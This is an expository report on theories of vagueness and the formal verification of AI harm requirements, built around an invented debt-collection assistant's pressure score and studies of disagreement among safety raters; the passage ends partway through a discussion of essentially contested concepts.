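# Theories of vagueness and the formal verification of harm

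## Why "harmful" is vague, and what verification requires of it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check by computer, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have used it on flight-control software, railway signalling, cryptographic code and compilers. The requirements there tend to be exact from the start, such as that an array index stays within its bounds or that a program never divides by zero. "Harmful" and "manipulative" are everyday words that apply in degrees and have no agreed boundary, so before anyone can prove that an AI system is never harmful or manipulative, someone has to replace the word with an exact mathematical condition. Philosophers and linguists call such words vague, and they have several well-developed theories of vagueness that differ on how an exact condition relates to the word it replaces.

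### What a verification proves

A verification needs a model of the system, a specification, and a proof or exhaustive check that the model meets the specification. The model describes the system's possible states and the steps that lead from one state to the next. A run of the system is a sequence of these states. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, and it divides all conceivable runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The system meets the specification if every run it can produce is acceptable. Testing cannot establish that a system never does something, because each test produces a single run and the claim covers every possible run, including untested ones.

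A finite proof can cover runs of any length by using induction. If a condition holds at the start and every possible step preserves it, then it holds in every state the system can reach. Computer scientists call such a condition an invariant. If the system has few enough states, a computer can check every reachable state instead.

Verification is sound if it never reports a requirement as met when it is not. A false alarm is a warning about a violation that cannot happen. Sound tools often raise false alarms because they overestimate what the system can do. For example, if x lies between 1 and 8 and y between −4 and 4, a tool that tracks only the range of each variable calculates that x + y lies between −3 and 12. In the real program, x may be high only when y is low, so that the sum never gets near 12. The tool will still warn that the sum could reach 12, because it doesn't track how x and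 y are related. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, implies that no automatic tool can handle every program and every specification without either missing violations or raising false alarms. For a claim that a system is *never* harmful, soundness matters more than avoiding false alarms, because a missed violation makes the claim false, while a false alarm only wastes time.

Formal verification relies on predicates, which are expressions, such as "is harmful", that are true or false of things. In a formal requirement, a predicate is a function that assigns each state either "true" or "false". Classical logic treats predicates the same way. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (Bennett and Gomez Alvarez, 2023) explains that a classical predicate denotes a fixed set of objects and is true of an object exactly when the object belongs to that set. It is not obvious that everyday predicates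 behave like this.

### Two gaps

A system can fall short of "never harmful" in two ways. It may fail the formal predicate, because the code does something the specification forbids or because the model leaves out some behaviour of the real system. Or it may satisfy the predicate, but the predicate does not match what "harmful" means. Verification can address the first kind of failure but not the second, because it takes the predicate as an input and does not check it against the meaning of the word.

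The University of Texas at Austin's *Taming Vagueness in Formal Applications*, part of a logic textbook, shows how people normally turn a vague word into a precise predicate. A factory rule that the line must stop if the machine "gets hot" is unacceptable as a specification, but a rule that it must stop when the compressor's internal temperature exceeds 150 °F is acceptable. The textbook also gives several exact versions of a rule that only rich people may invest in a certain fund, including a net worth above $10 million, a net worth above $100 million, and an annual income above $1 million. Any of these could match somebody's idea of "rich", but they differ in what they measure as well as in the threshold. An heir with a $20 million estate and little income is rich by the $10 million rule but not by the income rule. A programmer could implement any of the rules and prove the implementation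 correct, but the proof would not help anyone choose between them.

According to *A Case for Specification Validation* (2008), most software errors arise while people are working out the requirements, and these errors are more likely to affect safety than errors of design or coding. An ordinary requirements error is a failure to write down what somebody wanted. A vague word raises a different problem, because people may want exactly what the word expresses, and it is unclear whether any exact condition expresses that.

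### A debt-collection assistant

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a lender has an AI assistant talk to people who have fallen behind on their payments. Each conversation has a pressure score p, from 0 to 100. Everyone agrees that a conversation is not harmful if p is below 40 and is harmful if p is 60 or more. Any threshold t from 40 to 60 is acceptable, and once t is chosen, "harmful" means that p is at least t.

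Real harm is much more complicated than this example, which assumes a single scale, perfect measurement and full agreement on the clear cases. The example also ignores higher-order vagueness, the fact that the borderline region usually has blurred edges of its own. These simplifications are still useful, because vagueness remains after they remove the other difficulties, which is good evidence that it is a separate problem.

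A conversation at p = 50 is a borderline case, one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when one knows the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which some better method of inquiry would settle, from absolute ones, which no method would. Its example is a boy who is hard to classify as obese by eye. His mother can calculate his body mass index and then consult a weight-for-height chart, and each step settles some doubts. He is an absolute borderline case only if he would still be unclear after every possible test. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew attention to this kind of uncertainty in a 1902 dictionary entry. He attributed it to indeterminacy in the speaker's habits of language rather than to ignorance of the facts.

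Height is an even plainer example. Burnett and Sutton (2020), in *Vagueness and Natural Language Semantics*, imagine wondering whether a man called John is tall and then learning that he is exactly 5 feet 11 inches. The exact measurement doesn't settle whether he is tall. The same is true of the debt collector example. If half the transcript is missing, reading the other half may resolve a reviewer's uncertainty, but a reviewer who has read every word and knows that p is exactly 50 can still be unsure whether to call the conversation harmful.

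### Tolerance and the sorites

The point where harm begins is hard to find because of tolerance, the apparent principle that a tiny change never makes the difference between a word applying and not applying. The philosopher Crispin Wright introduced the term in the 1970s. A tall person who lost a millimetre would still seem tall, and one extra point of pressure does not seem to turn an acceptable conversation into a harmful one.

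Tolerance looks innocent and leads straight to disaster. A sorites argument repeats a tolerance step until it reaches an absurd conclusion. The name comes from the Greek *soros*, a heap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that the usual credit for the puzzle goes to Eubulides, in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap; if one grain doesn't, two don't; if two don't, three don't; and so on up to a million. To build such an argument one needs an ordered series of cases, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that clearly applies at one end and clearly fails to apply at the other. The pressure score supplies all of this. Keeping to whole numbers:

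1. A conversation at p = 0 is not harmful.
2. For every score n below 100, if a conversation at p = n is not harmful, then one at p = n + 1 is not harmful either.
3. Therefore a conversation at p = 100 is not harmful.

The argument also works in reverse. If we start from the harmful conversation at p = 100 and subtract one point at a time, we conclude that the mildest reminder about an unpaid bill is harmful.

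Since the first premise is true and the conclusion false, the obvious premise to reject is the second, and most theorists do reject it in some form. But in classical logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, denying that every step preserves the word's application is the same as asserting that some step does not. So there is a score n at which a conversation is not harmful while a conversation at n + 1 is. That is a sharp boundary, which vague words seem to lack. Theories of vagueness are largely different responses to this problem.

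The sorites has the same form as an invariant proof in verification, which shows that a condition holds at the start and that each step preserves it, then concludes that it holds throughout. In a verification, however, someone has proved the step for an exactly defined condition, whereas the sorites relies on a step that merely sounds right of a vague word, and a hundred such steps can lead to an absurd conclusion. Replacing the vague word with an exact predicate makes the proof possible by giving up tolerance, the feature that makes the word vague. For example, "p is below 50" is true at 49 and false at 50, so the step from 49 to 50 fails and the sorites argument stops there.

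### Vagueness, ambiguity and generality

People often call a requirement "vague" when it has a different defect, such as ambiguity. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings. "Child" can mean anybody's offspring, of any age, or a young person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can settle which by saying which was meant. A rule that the assistant must not mention a "charge" is also ambiguous, since a charge may be a fee or an accusation, and its author can clarify it in one sentence. Vagueness is harder to remove. Even when "child" definitely means a young person, it still has borderline cases, and a speaker cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it to. Narrowing the topic does not help much either, since "harmful to a pensioner with no savings" is more specific than "harmful" but also has borderline cases.

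Generality is also different from vagueness. A general word covers many sorts of thing, as "child" covers both boys and girls. "Prime number" is general because it applies to infinitely many numbers, yet it is perfectly precise. "Harmful" is general because it covers threats, humiliation and relentless repetition. Listing these would make the requirement more detailed but still leave open how much repetition is relentless. Some disagreements about harm come from differences in people's values, and clarifying borderline cases will not resolve those.

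### A proof that p never reaches 50

Suppose the lender's engineers pick 50 as the threshold and build a guard into the assistant. The score, p, starts at 0 and changes only when the assistant sends a message. Before sending one, the assistant calculates what p would become, and if the result is 50 or more, it sends nothing. The engineers then prove by induction that p never reaches 50. It starts below 50, and at each step the assistant either sends a message that leaves p below 50 or sends nothing and leaves p unchanged. So p is below 50 in every state the system can reach. If the model is accurate, further testing could not make this result more certain.

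The theorem shows that no conversation reaches p = 50, so if harm begins at 50 or higher, the assistant is never harmful. But 45 is an equally acceptable place to draw the line, and the theorem does not rule out a conversation at p = 47, though it doesn't show that one will occur. The proof therefore leaves open whether the assistant is ever harmful. Further checking of the proof would not settle this, because the doubt is about the choice of 50, which the engineers made before the proof began.

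Philosophers disagree about how much engineers can settle by deciding what "harmful" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who stipulates a cut-off has departed from ordinary usage, and can end up changing the topic to one that merely sounds the same. We can judge the new meaning by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much of the old usage it preserves, but not by whether it is true. MacFarlane's *Vagueness as Indecision* is more permissive. It describes a supervisor in an apple-sorting plant who declares an 84 mm apple large and an 83 mm apple medium. Insisting on that line would be strange in most conversations, because people usually want some freedom to adjust it as new cases come up. It may be sensible in the plant, where every apple has to go in some crate and the workers need a rule they can apply. On MacFarlane's account, nothing in the meaning of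 "large" forbids the line, and tolerance is only a sense that a proposal to draw a sharp line would usually be a bad one.

Much like the supervisor, a verifier needs "harmful" to be either true or false of every state, and the score makes the rule easy to apply. That seems a good reason for drawing a line somewhere. But members of the public who hear "proved never harmful" may not take "harmful" in the engineers' sense, and a lender who advertises the theorem in those terms is relying on them not to notice the difference. The accurate description is "proved never to reach a pressure score of 50."

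### Four accounts of p = 50

Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many acceptable exact meanings and that nobody has chosen between them. Each of these meanings is called a precisification, and here each threshold from 40 to 60 gives one. A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every precisification, and supervaluationists usually identify truth with supertruth. "A conversation at p = 50 is harmful" is true for thresholds up to 50 and false for those above, so it is neither true nor false. But "It is either harmful or not harmful" is true, because every threshold puts the conversation on one side or the other.

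Fuzzy logic replaces the choice between true and false with a degree of truth, a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). In the example, a conversation is harmful to degree (p − 40)/20, cut off at 0 and 1, so at p = 50 the degree is 0.5. One more point of pressure raises it only to 0.55. A large part of the theory's appeal is that no single point moves a conversation from plainly acceptable to plainly harmful. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez describe fuzzy logic as the dominant approach to vagueness among computer scientists, while many philosophers prefer some form of supervaluationism.

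Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can know. The conversation at p = 50 is therefore either harmful or not, but people don't know which. Timothy Williamson, one of the view's main defenders, explains why with a margin-for-error principle, which says that someone knows a word applies to a case only if it also applies to all sufficiently similar cases. Near the boundary that condition fails, so a correct verdict there is lucky. Epistemicism keeps classical logic, but it implies that the meaning of "harmful" contains a hidden cut-off. Even epistemicists admit that this is hard to believe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

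Degree semantics is a linguistic theory that starts from the grammar of graded adjectives. Such an adjective maps things to a scale, and its plain form applies to those that reach a threshold. The comparative form only compares two positions on the scale, so it needs no threshold. Kennedy uses this difference in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* to explain why "taller" is precise and "tall" is vague. If pressure is the scale for harm, a conversation at p = 51 is definitely more harmful than one at p = 50. Whether the conversation at p = 50 is harmful at all depends on whether the threshold in that context is 50 or lower.

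Degree semantics describes the threshold's place in the meaning of the word, and it can be combined with almost any view of why the threshold is so hard to locate. It therefore doesn't compete with the other three theories in the way they compete with each other. In a 2007 article that MacFarlane quotes, Kennedy borrowed Williamson's answer and assumed a sharp cut-off in an unknown place. Kennedy also mentions versions in which the context fixes the threshold only partially, as a supervaluationist would have it, and grants that building a threshold into the grammar in these ways adds no new answer to the sorites. A fuzzy version could replace the single cut-off with a curve from degrees of size to degrees of truth.

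MacFarlane doubts that either the hidden cut-off or the fuzzy curve can explain how people communicate. Speakers who do not know where the cut-off is can hardly rely on shared knowledge of it, and a whole curve is even harder to agree on than a point. This is a serious objection to both as accounts of conversation, but it has less force against an engineer, who can write the curve or the threshold into the specification for everyone to read. An engineer who writes "harmful means p is at least t" must still choose t, and the theorem about 50 is only as good a guarantee against harm as the reasons for choosing 50.

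## Finding the borderline cases in people's labels

In the invented debt-collection example, the borderline region runs from 40 to 60 by assumption. For a real system, someone has to find those two numbers, usually by showing people cases and asking which are harmful. A case is probably clear if nearly everyone gives the same answer, and it may be borderline if people split or hesitate, though people also split for reasons unrelated to vagueness.

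### How many people, and which examples

Most labelling projects ask three to five people about each example, which is too few to tell borderline cases from clear ones. Suppose exactly half of all competent speakers would call a conversation harmful. Three randomly chosen raters will still all agree one time in four, and the conversation will look clear. If 90% of speakers would call it harmful, three raters will split 27% of the time, and it will look disputed. With 100 raters, if the true share is half, the measured share will nearly always fall between 40% and 60%.

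Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 raters in the United States judge the same 350 short conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. This part of the dataset is called DICES-350. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 judgments of each conversation. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and policy violations. A single "yes" made a rater's overall verdict "unsafe". If there was no "yes", a single "unsure" made the verdict "unsure". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The 6% is a minimum for how often raters hesitated, because a "yes" to any question overrides an "unsure" on another.

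Safety experts labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30% of cases, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided split, so the experts, who also write guidelines for raters, seem to have applied a lower threshold for "unsafe" than the crowd did. Anyone verifying harm therefore has to decide whose use of "harmful" the predicate should match.

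The examples should cover the whole scale, from plainly harmless to plainly harmful, because the selection affects how much disagreement appears. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) presents DIVE, a dataset of 31,980 responses from 637 raters to 1,000 AI-generated images, each paired with its prompt. Reliability between raters was low, at 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. But the researchers chose the images from a pool of over 6,000 that already had six safety labels each, and gave priority to those whose labels split three against three. The 0.24 is therefore weak evidence of how often people disagree over images in general. Favouring disputed examples makes sense for studying disagreement, but a verifier also needs clear cases to establish where the borderline region ends.

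### What to ask

Answers to a yes-or-no question don't show which raters find both answers reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of question with asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. Suppose 60% of raters answer "harmful" when they have to choose. It might be that 60% are sure the conversation is harmful and 40% are sure it isn't. Or 20% might be sure it is harmful, while the other 80% find both answers reasonable and half of them happen to pick "harmful". Both situations produce the same totals, so collecting more yes-or-no answers will not distinguish them.

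In Guerdan and colleagues' model, a forced answer depends on which answers the rater finds reasonable on careful reflection, on lapses of attention, and on how the rater picks when more than one answer seems reasonable. One table of probabilities converts the considered answers into the answers raters would select, errors included, and a second converts those into forced choices. Recovering the considered answers from forced choices requires both tables, which can't be estimated from forced choices alone. When Guerdan and colleagues compared AI systems as judges of toxic comments, the usual forced-choice method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their own method picked.

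An "unsure" button helps, but raters can press it for two different reasons. In DIVE, raters could use it when they missed a cultural reference or when the image was too poor to judge. Those are relative borderline cases, which more information would settle. A better form would offer both "I would need to know more" and "I know enough, and it could go either way", because only the second answer points to an absolute borderline case.

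Asking the same people again can also help find borderline cases. In experiments from the 1970s on everyday categories, such as whether an olive is a fruit, the items people disagreed about were also the ones on which individuals changed their answers weeks later. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, tested whether an "unsure" option would make people's answers more consistent. They gave 32 students 150 statements and repeated them after a week. Half the students could answer only "true" or "false", and the other half could also say they were not completely sure. The extra option raised consistency from 0.82 to 0.90 for general knowledge but made no difference for categories (0.82 without it and 0.81 with it).

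People seem to have a less stable sense of which cases are borderline than of which facts they don't know. Hampton and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which people compare an item with an unstable threshold. Adding an "unsure" option replaces that threshold with two that are equally unstable. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not to treat the "unsure" answers as a direct measure of the borderline region.

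Asking raters to label the same items again also helps explain their disagreements. A rater who disagrees with everyone but gives the same answers each time probably has a firm threshold of their own, while one whose answers keep changing is undecided or careless. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks for this reason, and its authors knew of no earlier hate-speech project that had used them.

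### Reading graded scores

Graded questions, such as DIVE's five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", record differences that yes-or-no answers lose. But people use scales differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) describes each rater by a set of curves. For each score k, a curve gives the probability that the rater will award at least k to an example, given how severe the rater perceives it to be. This probability never falls as perceived severity rises. The severity at which it passes one half is a natural estimate of the rater's threshold for "at least k", and two raters' thresholds for "at least 3" may differ.

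True severity isn't observable, so Mishra and colleagues used two stand-ins, the labels of trained raters following guidelines and the scores of the rest of the crowd. They measured whether an example was more likely to be severe when a group scored it higher, and whether the group's scores separated severe examples from mild ones. Compared with the trained raters' labels, the scores of Latinx and East Asian groups in DIVE followed fine gradations of severity least closely, though they separated severe from mild examples about as well as other groups' scores. Compared with the crowd's scores, those of Black groups ranked lowest on both measures.

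A low result shows that raw averages are hard to interpret, because they mix people's opinions of the example with their habits in using the scale. For example, an average of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 doesn't mean that a conversation is half harmful. Because the ranking depends on the standard, a low result doesn't mean the group rates badly.

### What a majority vote removes

Most projects reduce several labels to one by majority vote, which hides disagreement between raters. In HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. After a majority vote, a post that two raters called hateful and one called offensive has the same label as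 a post that all three called hateful.

Among 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had only "hateful" and "offensive" labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters put the threshold for hate in different places. The words raters highlighted support this. In 58% of cases where two raters gave such a post different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Raters who had misread the post would be unlikely to do that, but three raters per post are too few to rule out carelessness in any particular split. More than half of the disputed posts had at least one "normal" label, so raters also disagreed about whether posts were normal.

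The researchers also trained a classifier on the majority labels. It was right on about 80% of the unanimous posts and 58% of the disputed ones, and its average confidence was still 71% when it misclassified posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive. Its training data contained no sign that these posts were close calls. If engineers compute the predicate "harmful" with a classifier like this one, they lose the borderline region before the proof begins. Keeping each example's vote share requires no extra labeling and preserves this information at this stage, although training on vote shares did not make the classifier significantly more accurate on these posts.

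### Scoring disagreement

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) turns vote shares into a score called DELTA, designed for rules such as a university's policy on speech. Each rater says whether the rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. Answering "yes" only to the first question gives x = 1, answering "yes" only to the second gives x = 0, and giving the same answer to both gives x = 0.5. To apply the score to the debt collector, one could ask whether a conversation is harmful and whether it is harmless, and let x = 1 mean that the rater said "yes" only to "harmful".

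DELTA treats x as the probability that the rater would give a positive verdict. Write x̄ for the average of x over all raters. Now draw two raters at random, allowing the same person to come up twice, and get a verdict from each. The chance of a "yes" followed by a "no" is x̄(1 − x̄), and the chance of a "no" followed by a "yes" is the same, so the verdicts conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄). This is largest when x̄ is one half, where it equals one half. Dividing by that maximum gives a score from 0 to 1:

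d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The score for a whole rule is the average of d over the cases.

Disagreement of this kind has two sources, and a little algebra separates them. Let m be the average of x² over the raters. The average of x(1 − x) is then x̄ − m, and the variance of x, written s², is m − x̄². Adding the two makes m cancel and leaves x̄ − x̄², which is x̄(1 − x̄). Multiplying by 4 gives

d = 4 × (average of x(1 − x)) + 4s²

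The average measures indecision within raters, since x(1 − x) is zero for anyone who is certain. The variance measures conflict between raters, since it is zero when they all have the same x. Here are three invented panels of ten raters:

| Panel | x̄ | Indecision within raters | Conflict between raters | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five at 0 and five at 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
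| Two at 0, four at 0.5 and four at 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

The top two panels have the same score, but in one nobody can decide, while in the other everyone has decided and they are split evenly between opposing answers. Anyone who reports d should therefore also report its two parts.

The split is only as accurate as the values of x. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A rater may say that the rule neither permits nor prohibits this, which gives x = 0.5, but this may be because the rule doesn't cover the case, not because the case is borderline. Conversely, a rater who leans only slightly towards "harmful" may answer both questions that way and count as completely certain. Asking several times and averaging the answers gives a finer value of x.

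### Can language models stand in for the raters?

A hundred human raters are expensive, so Dong and colleagues also had a language model play 30 stakeholders with different views. They compared the simulated answers with human ones on 20 campus speech policies, each applied to 20 cases based on real controversies and judged by 30 US adults, balanced between Democrats, Republicans and independents. The rank correlation between simulated and human scores was 0.48, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Asking a model directly how ambiguous each policy was gave a much weaker match.

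A correlation of 0.48 is moderate and comes from a single subject. The simulated verdicts came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model well behind today's best, so a newer one might do better. But the test compared the order of whole policies, while a verifier needs the vote share at particular points on the scale, which is harder to get right. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that language models did not reliably reproduce the judgments of raters from different cultures, though fine-tuned models could identify the examples on which those raters would disagree. For now it seems best to let models help choose the conversations and have people label them.

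### From disagreement to vagueness

A case can have a high d without being borderline, because confident people often disagree. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters judged whether one sentence followed from another and could choose more than one label. They chose a single label in 83% of responses, so much of the variation was between people with clear opinions.

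A supervaluationist could reply that each confident rater has settled on one acceptable threshold. That is plausible if the raters would accept the other answer as a reasonable use of the word. If they insist that the others are wrong, the dispute may be about values instead. Researchers could get some evidence by asking raters whether someone who understood the word and knew the facts could reasonably answer differently, and can get more from models of individual annotators.

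Some disagreement isn't about harm. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) read the 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters had left and found complaints about distorted faces, poor image quality and pictures that did not match their prompts. Raters marked one image, made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", as violent 28 times, and some commented that the paint looked like blood. They were unsure what the picture showed rather than where harm begins.

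The inference can also fail in the other direction. If every rater finds both answers reasonable but picks "harmful" to be safe, the forced labels are unanimous and d is 0, even though nobody thinks the case is clear.

### Estimating the range of thresholds

Suppose the lender's engineers have dealt with these problems and 100 raters have judged conversations at nine pressure scores. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example:

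| Pressure score p | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "harmful" | 0% | 1% | 5% | 21% | 50% | 79% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| d | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0 |

A majority vote would reduce this table to a single threshold at 50. To recover a range, the engineers have to decide how much dissent to allow in a clear case. They shouldn't require unanimity, since a few people always press the wrong button. If they allow 5% dissent, the range of acceptable thresholds runs from 40 to 60. If they allow 1%, it runs from 35 to 65. The data don't determine how much dissent to allow, so the engineers should state their choice next to the result.

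If each rater has a fixed threshold and applies it without error, the share answering "harmful" at a given score is the share of raters whose thresholds are at or below that score. The range from 40 to 60 then contains the middle 90% of the raters' thresholds. But the same table could come from 100 people who all have a threshold of 50 and apply it unsteadily. The engineers can distinguish the two cases only by repeating the questions. They can then fit a curve to each rater's answers, using its midpoint as the rater's threshold and its steepness as a measure of how steadily the rater applies it.

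The shares in the table follow a bell curve with a variance of about 37. If repeat labelling shows that people's unsteadiness accounts for 21 of that, the thresholds themselves have a variance of 16, and the middle 90% of them lie between about 43 and 57. A cautious verifier would still treat 40 to 60 as the borderline range, because a competent speaker's wavering over a conversation at 41 is some evidence that the word's use is not settled there.

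When each rater has answered only a few questions, the individual curves are unreliable. A multilevel model, the kind Saakyan and colleagues used, treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's general tendency, the example's general tendency and a remainder, and estimates them together. If there are several conversations at each pressure score, the model also helps avoid mistaking the effect of one odd conversation for an effect of its score.

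The edges of the range have a sampling error, which the engineers can estimate with a bootstrap. They draw 100 raters from their panel at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the edges, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the uncertainty. They should draw whole raters rather than single answers, because one person's answers tend to be correlated. Dong and colleagues drew separately within each political party to keep the panel's balance of parties. The engineers should redraw the conversations too, since different conversations would have given somewhat different shares.

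Even if every rater's threshold were known exactly, 100 raters with this spread would locate the lower edge only to within about 2.5 points, so it could be anywhere from 37.5 to 42.5. Halving that error takes 400 raters. Careless answers distort the estimated edges more than the midpoint. If 4% of the panel answered at random, the estimated lower edge would drop from 40 to about 39, while the midpoint would stay the same. A lender who wants to avoid the borderline region altogether should therefore keep p below about 37 rather than 40.

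A bootstrap cannot correct for people who were never on the panel. Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of these, a rater's cultural region helped predict the ratings even after allowing for demographic traits such as age and gender. They estimate that about 10% of the examples would probably pass as safe if the panel lacked raters from some cultures. A lender whose panel includes nobody who has fallen behind on a debt could get a very narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

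## Telling vagueness apart from unclear wording and disputes over values

Suppose the lender's raters split evenly over one conversation. Some of them may have misread the task, or the instructions may have two meanings, with half the panel following each. The conversation may be borderline. Or the raters may disagree about how a lender ought to treat people who owe it money. The labels look the same in each case, but the engineers should respond differently. Retraining the raters, for example, only helps if they made mistakes. If they disagree about values, retraining hides the disagreement by teaching them to give the answer the lender prefers.

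### Four causes and how to test for them

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, match three causes of disagreement with remedies. Mistakes call for training and quality control, ambiguous policies for clearer wording, and differences in values for deliberation about whose views to include. Vagueness isn't on their list, and none of these remedies suits it, because careful raters with perfectly clear instructions can still hesitate at p = 50. With vagueness added, the causes and tests look like this:

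| Cause | Test | Sign of this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater error | Point out what the rater missed and ask again | The rater withdraws the answer | Training and quality control |
| Ambiguous instructions | Ask each reading as a separate question | Raters agree on each question | Choose a reading and rewrite |
| Vagueness | Ask for a ranking, and whether the other answer is reasonable | Raters agree on the ranking and accept both answers | Keep the range of thresholds, or choose one and state it |
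| Dispute over values | Settle the facts and the wording, then ask for reasons | Raters still disagree and think the others are wrong | Deliberation, then a decision by someone accountable for it |

The test for ambiguity also needs to check whether raters would be content for the lender to use either reading of the question. Suppose the instructions ask whether "the conversation" harms the customer, and some raters judge only the assistant's messages while others judge the whole exchange. Asking about each separately would reveal the ambiguity. But if some raters insist that only one of these is the right question, they disagree about values as well as wording.

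Labels can also help to separate vagueness from disputes over values. If raters share a scale and differ only in their thresholds, a rater with a threshold of 45 will call harmful everything that a rater with a threshold of 55 does. Different thresholds on a single scale therefore can't explain why one rater objects to message A but not B while another objects to B but not A. Inconsistent raters will produce some of these disagreements by accident, so only those that persist when the raters label the messages again count as evidence of a dispute over values. Ambiguous instructions can produce them too, which is a reason to fix the wording first.

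### Inferring each rater's rules

Several of these tests rely on asking people for their reasons, but psychologists have found that people often report these inaccurately. Oesterling and colleagues therefore try to infer a rater's rules from the labels alone. They start with a list of concepts that may matter to safety, such as a mention of ammunition, and use software to mark which ones appear in each text. They then fit a simple model, called an Annotator Policy Model, to each rater's labels. One version adds up weights for the concepts present. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if these concepts appear together". Both treat a text as safe unless the concepts in it indicate otherwise. Since every rater's model uses the same concepts, the researchers can list the rules that one rater seems to follow and another doesn't.

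The fitted models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels that five language models gave to new examples. In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the fitted models recovered the difference. However, the rule-based version caught only 47% to 78% of the responses that the language models had labelled unsafe, so a rule's absence from a fitted model is weak evidence that the annotator doesn't follow it. None of these figures were measured on individual human raters, who may be less consistent.

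The researchers then applied the method to the human labels in DICES-350. Some raters made the error of marking a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. Experts had labeled such replies safe, and Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to an ambiguous policy. They attribute some differences between demographic groups to values. In one conversation, for example, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot eventually changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

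It is unclear why the objection to changing the subject counts as a dispute about wording while the Everest case counts as one about values. A rater who thinks a chatbot should confront racism has a moral view, and a new instruction saying that deflection is safe would overrule that view rather than clarify anything. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between ambiguity and pluralism is often blurry, because clarifying a policy can require a moral choice, and that their models identify who disagrees about what but not why. The method is also poorly suited to detecting vagueness because it treats concepts as either present or absent. A message with a mild threat can therefore look the same as one with a severe threat, and two raters who differ only over how severe is too severe may appear to follow unrelated rules.

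If disputes over values follow demographic lines, comparing groups of raters might reveal them. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied polarization, where answers cluster around separate peaks instead of one. If gender explains the polarization, men and women will each cluster around their own answer, and each group will be less polarized than random groups of the same size. On the DICES-350 question about racial bias, they found small but statistically significant effects for two racial groups (0.066 for Asian raters and 0.043 for African American raters, on a measure that can reach 1). Their formula contradicts their explanation of what a positive or negative sign means, so only the sizes are informative. They also warn against pooling comments, because two groups may object to different comments and the differences can cancel out.

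Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also looked for polarization that couldn't be explained by grouping the raters by any known or unknown trait. They found it in two datasets with about five raters per comment but not in DICES. This difference is at least partly due to arithmetic. DICES raters had three possible answers, so any seven of them must include three who agree, and three people who agree form an unpolarized group. The absence of unexplained polarization in DICES therefore doesn't show that any real trait accounts for the disagreement. Small demographic effects don't rule out a dispute over values either, since people of the same age, race and gender can have very different views about debt.

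### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes over a word continue after everyone has clarified what they mean. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that such disputes can be perfectly reasonable even though no argument will end them. Gallie's main examples were art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life, and the paper sets seven conditions:

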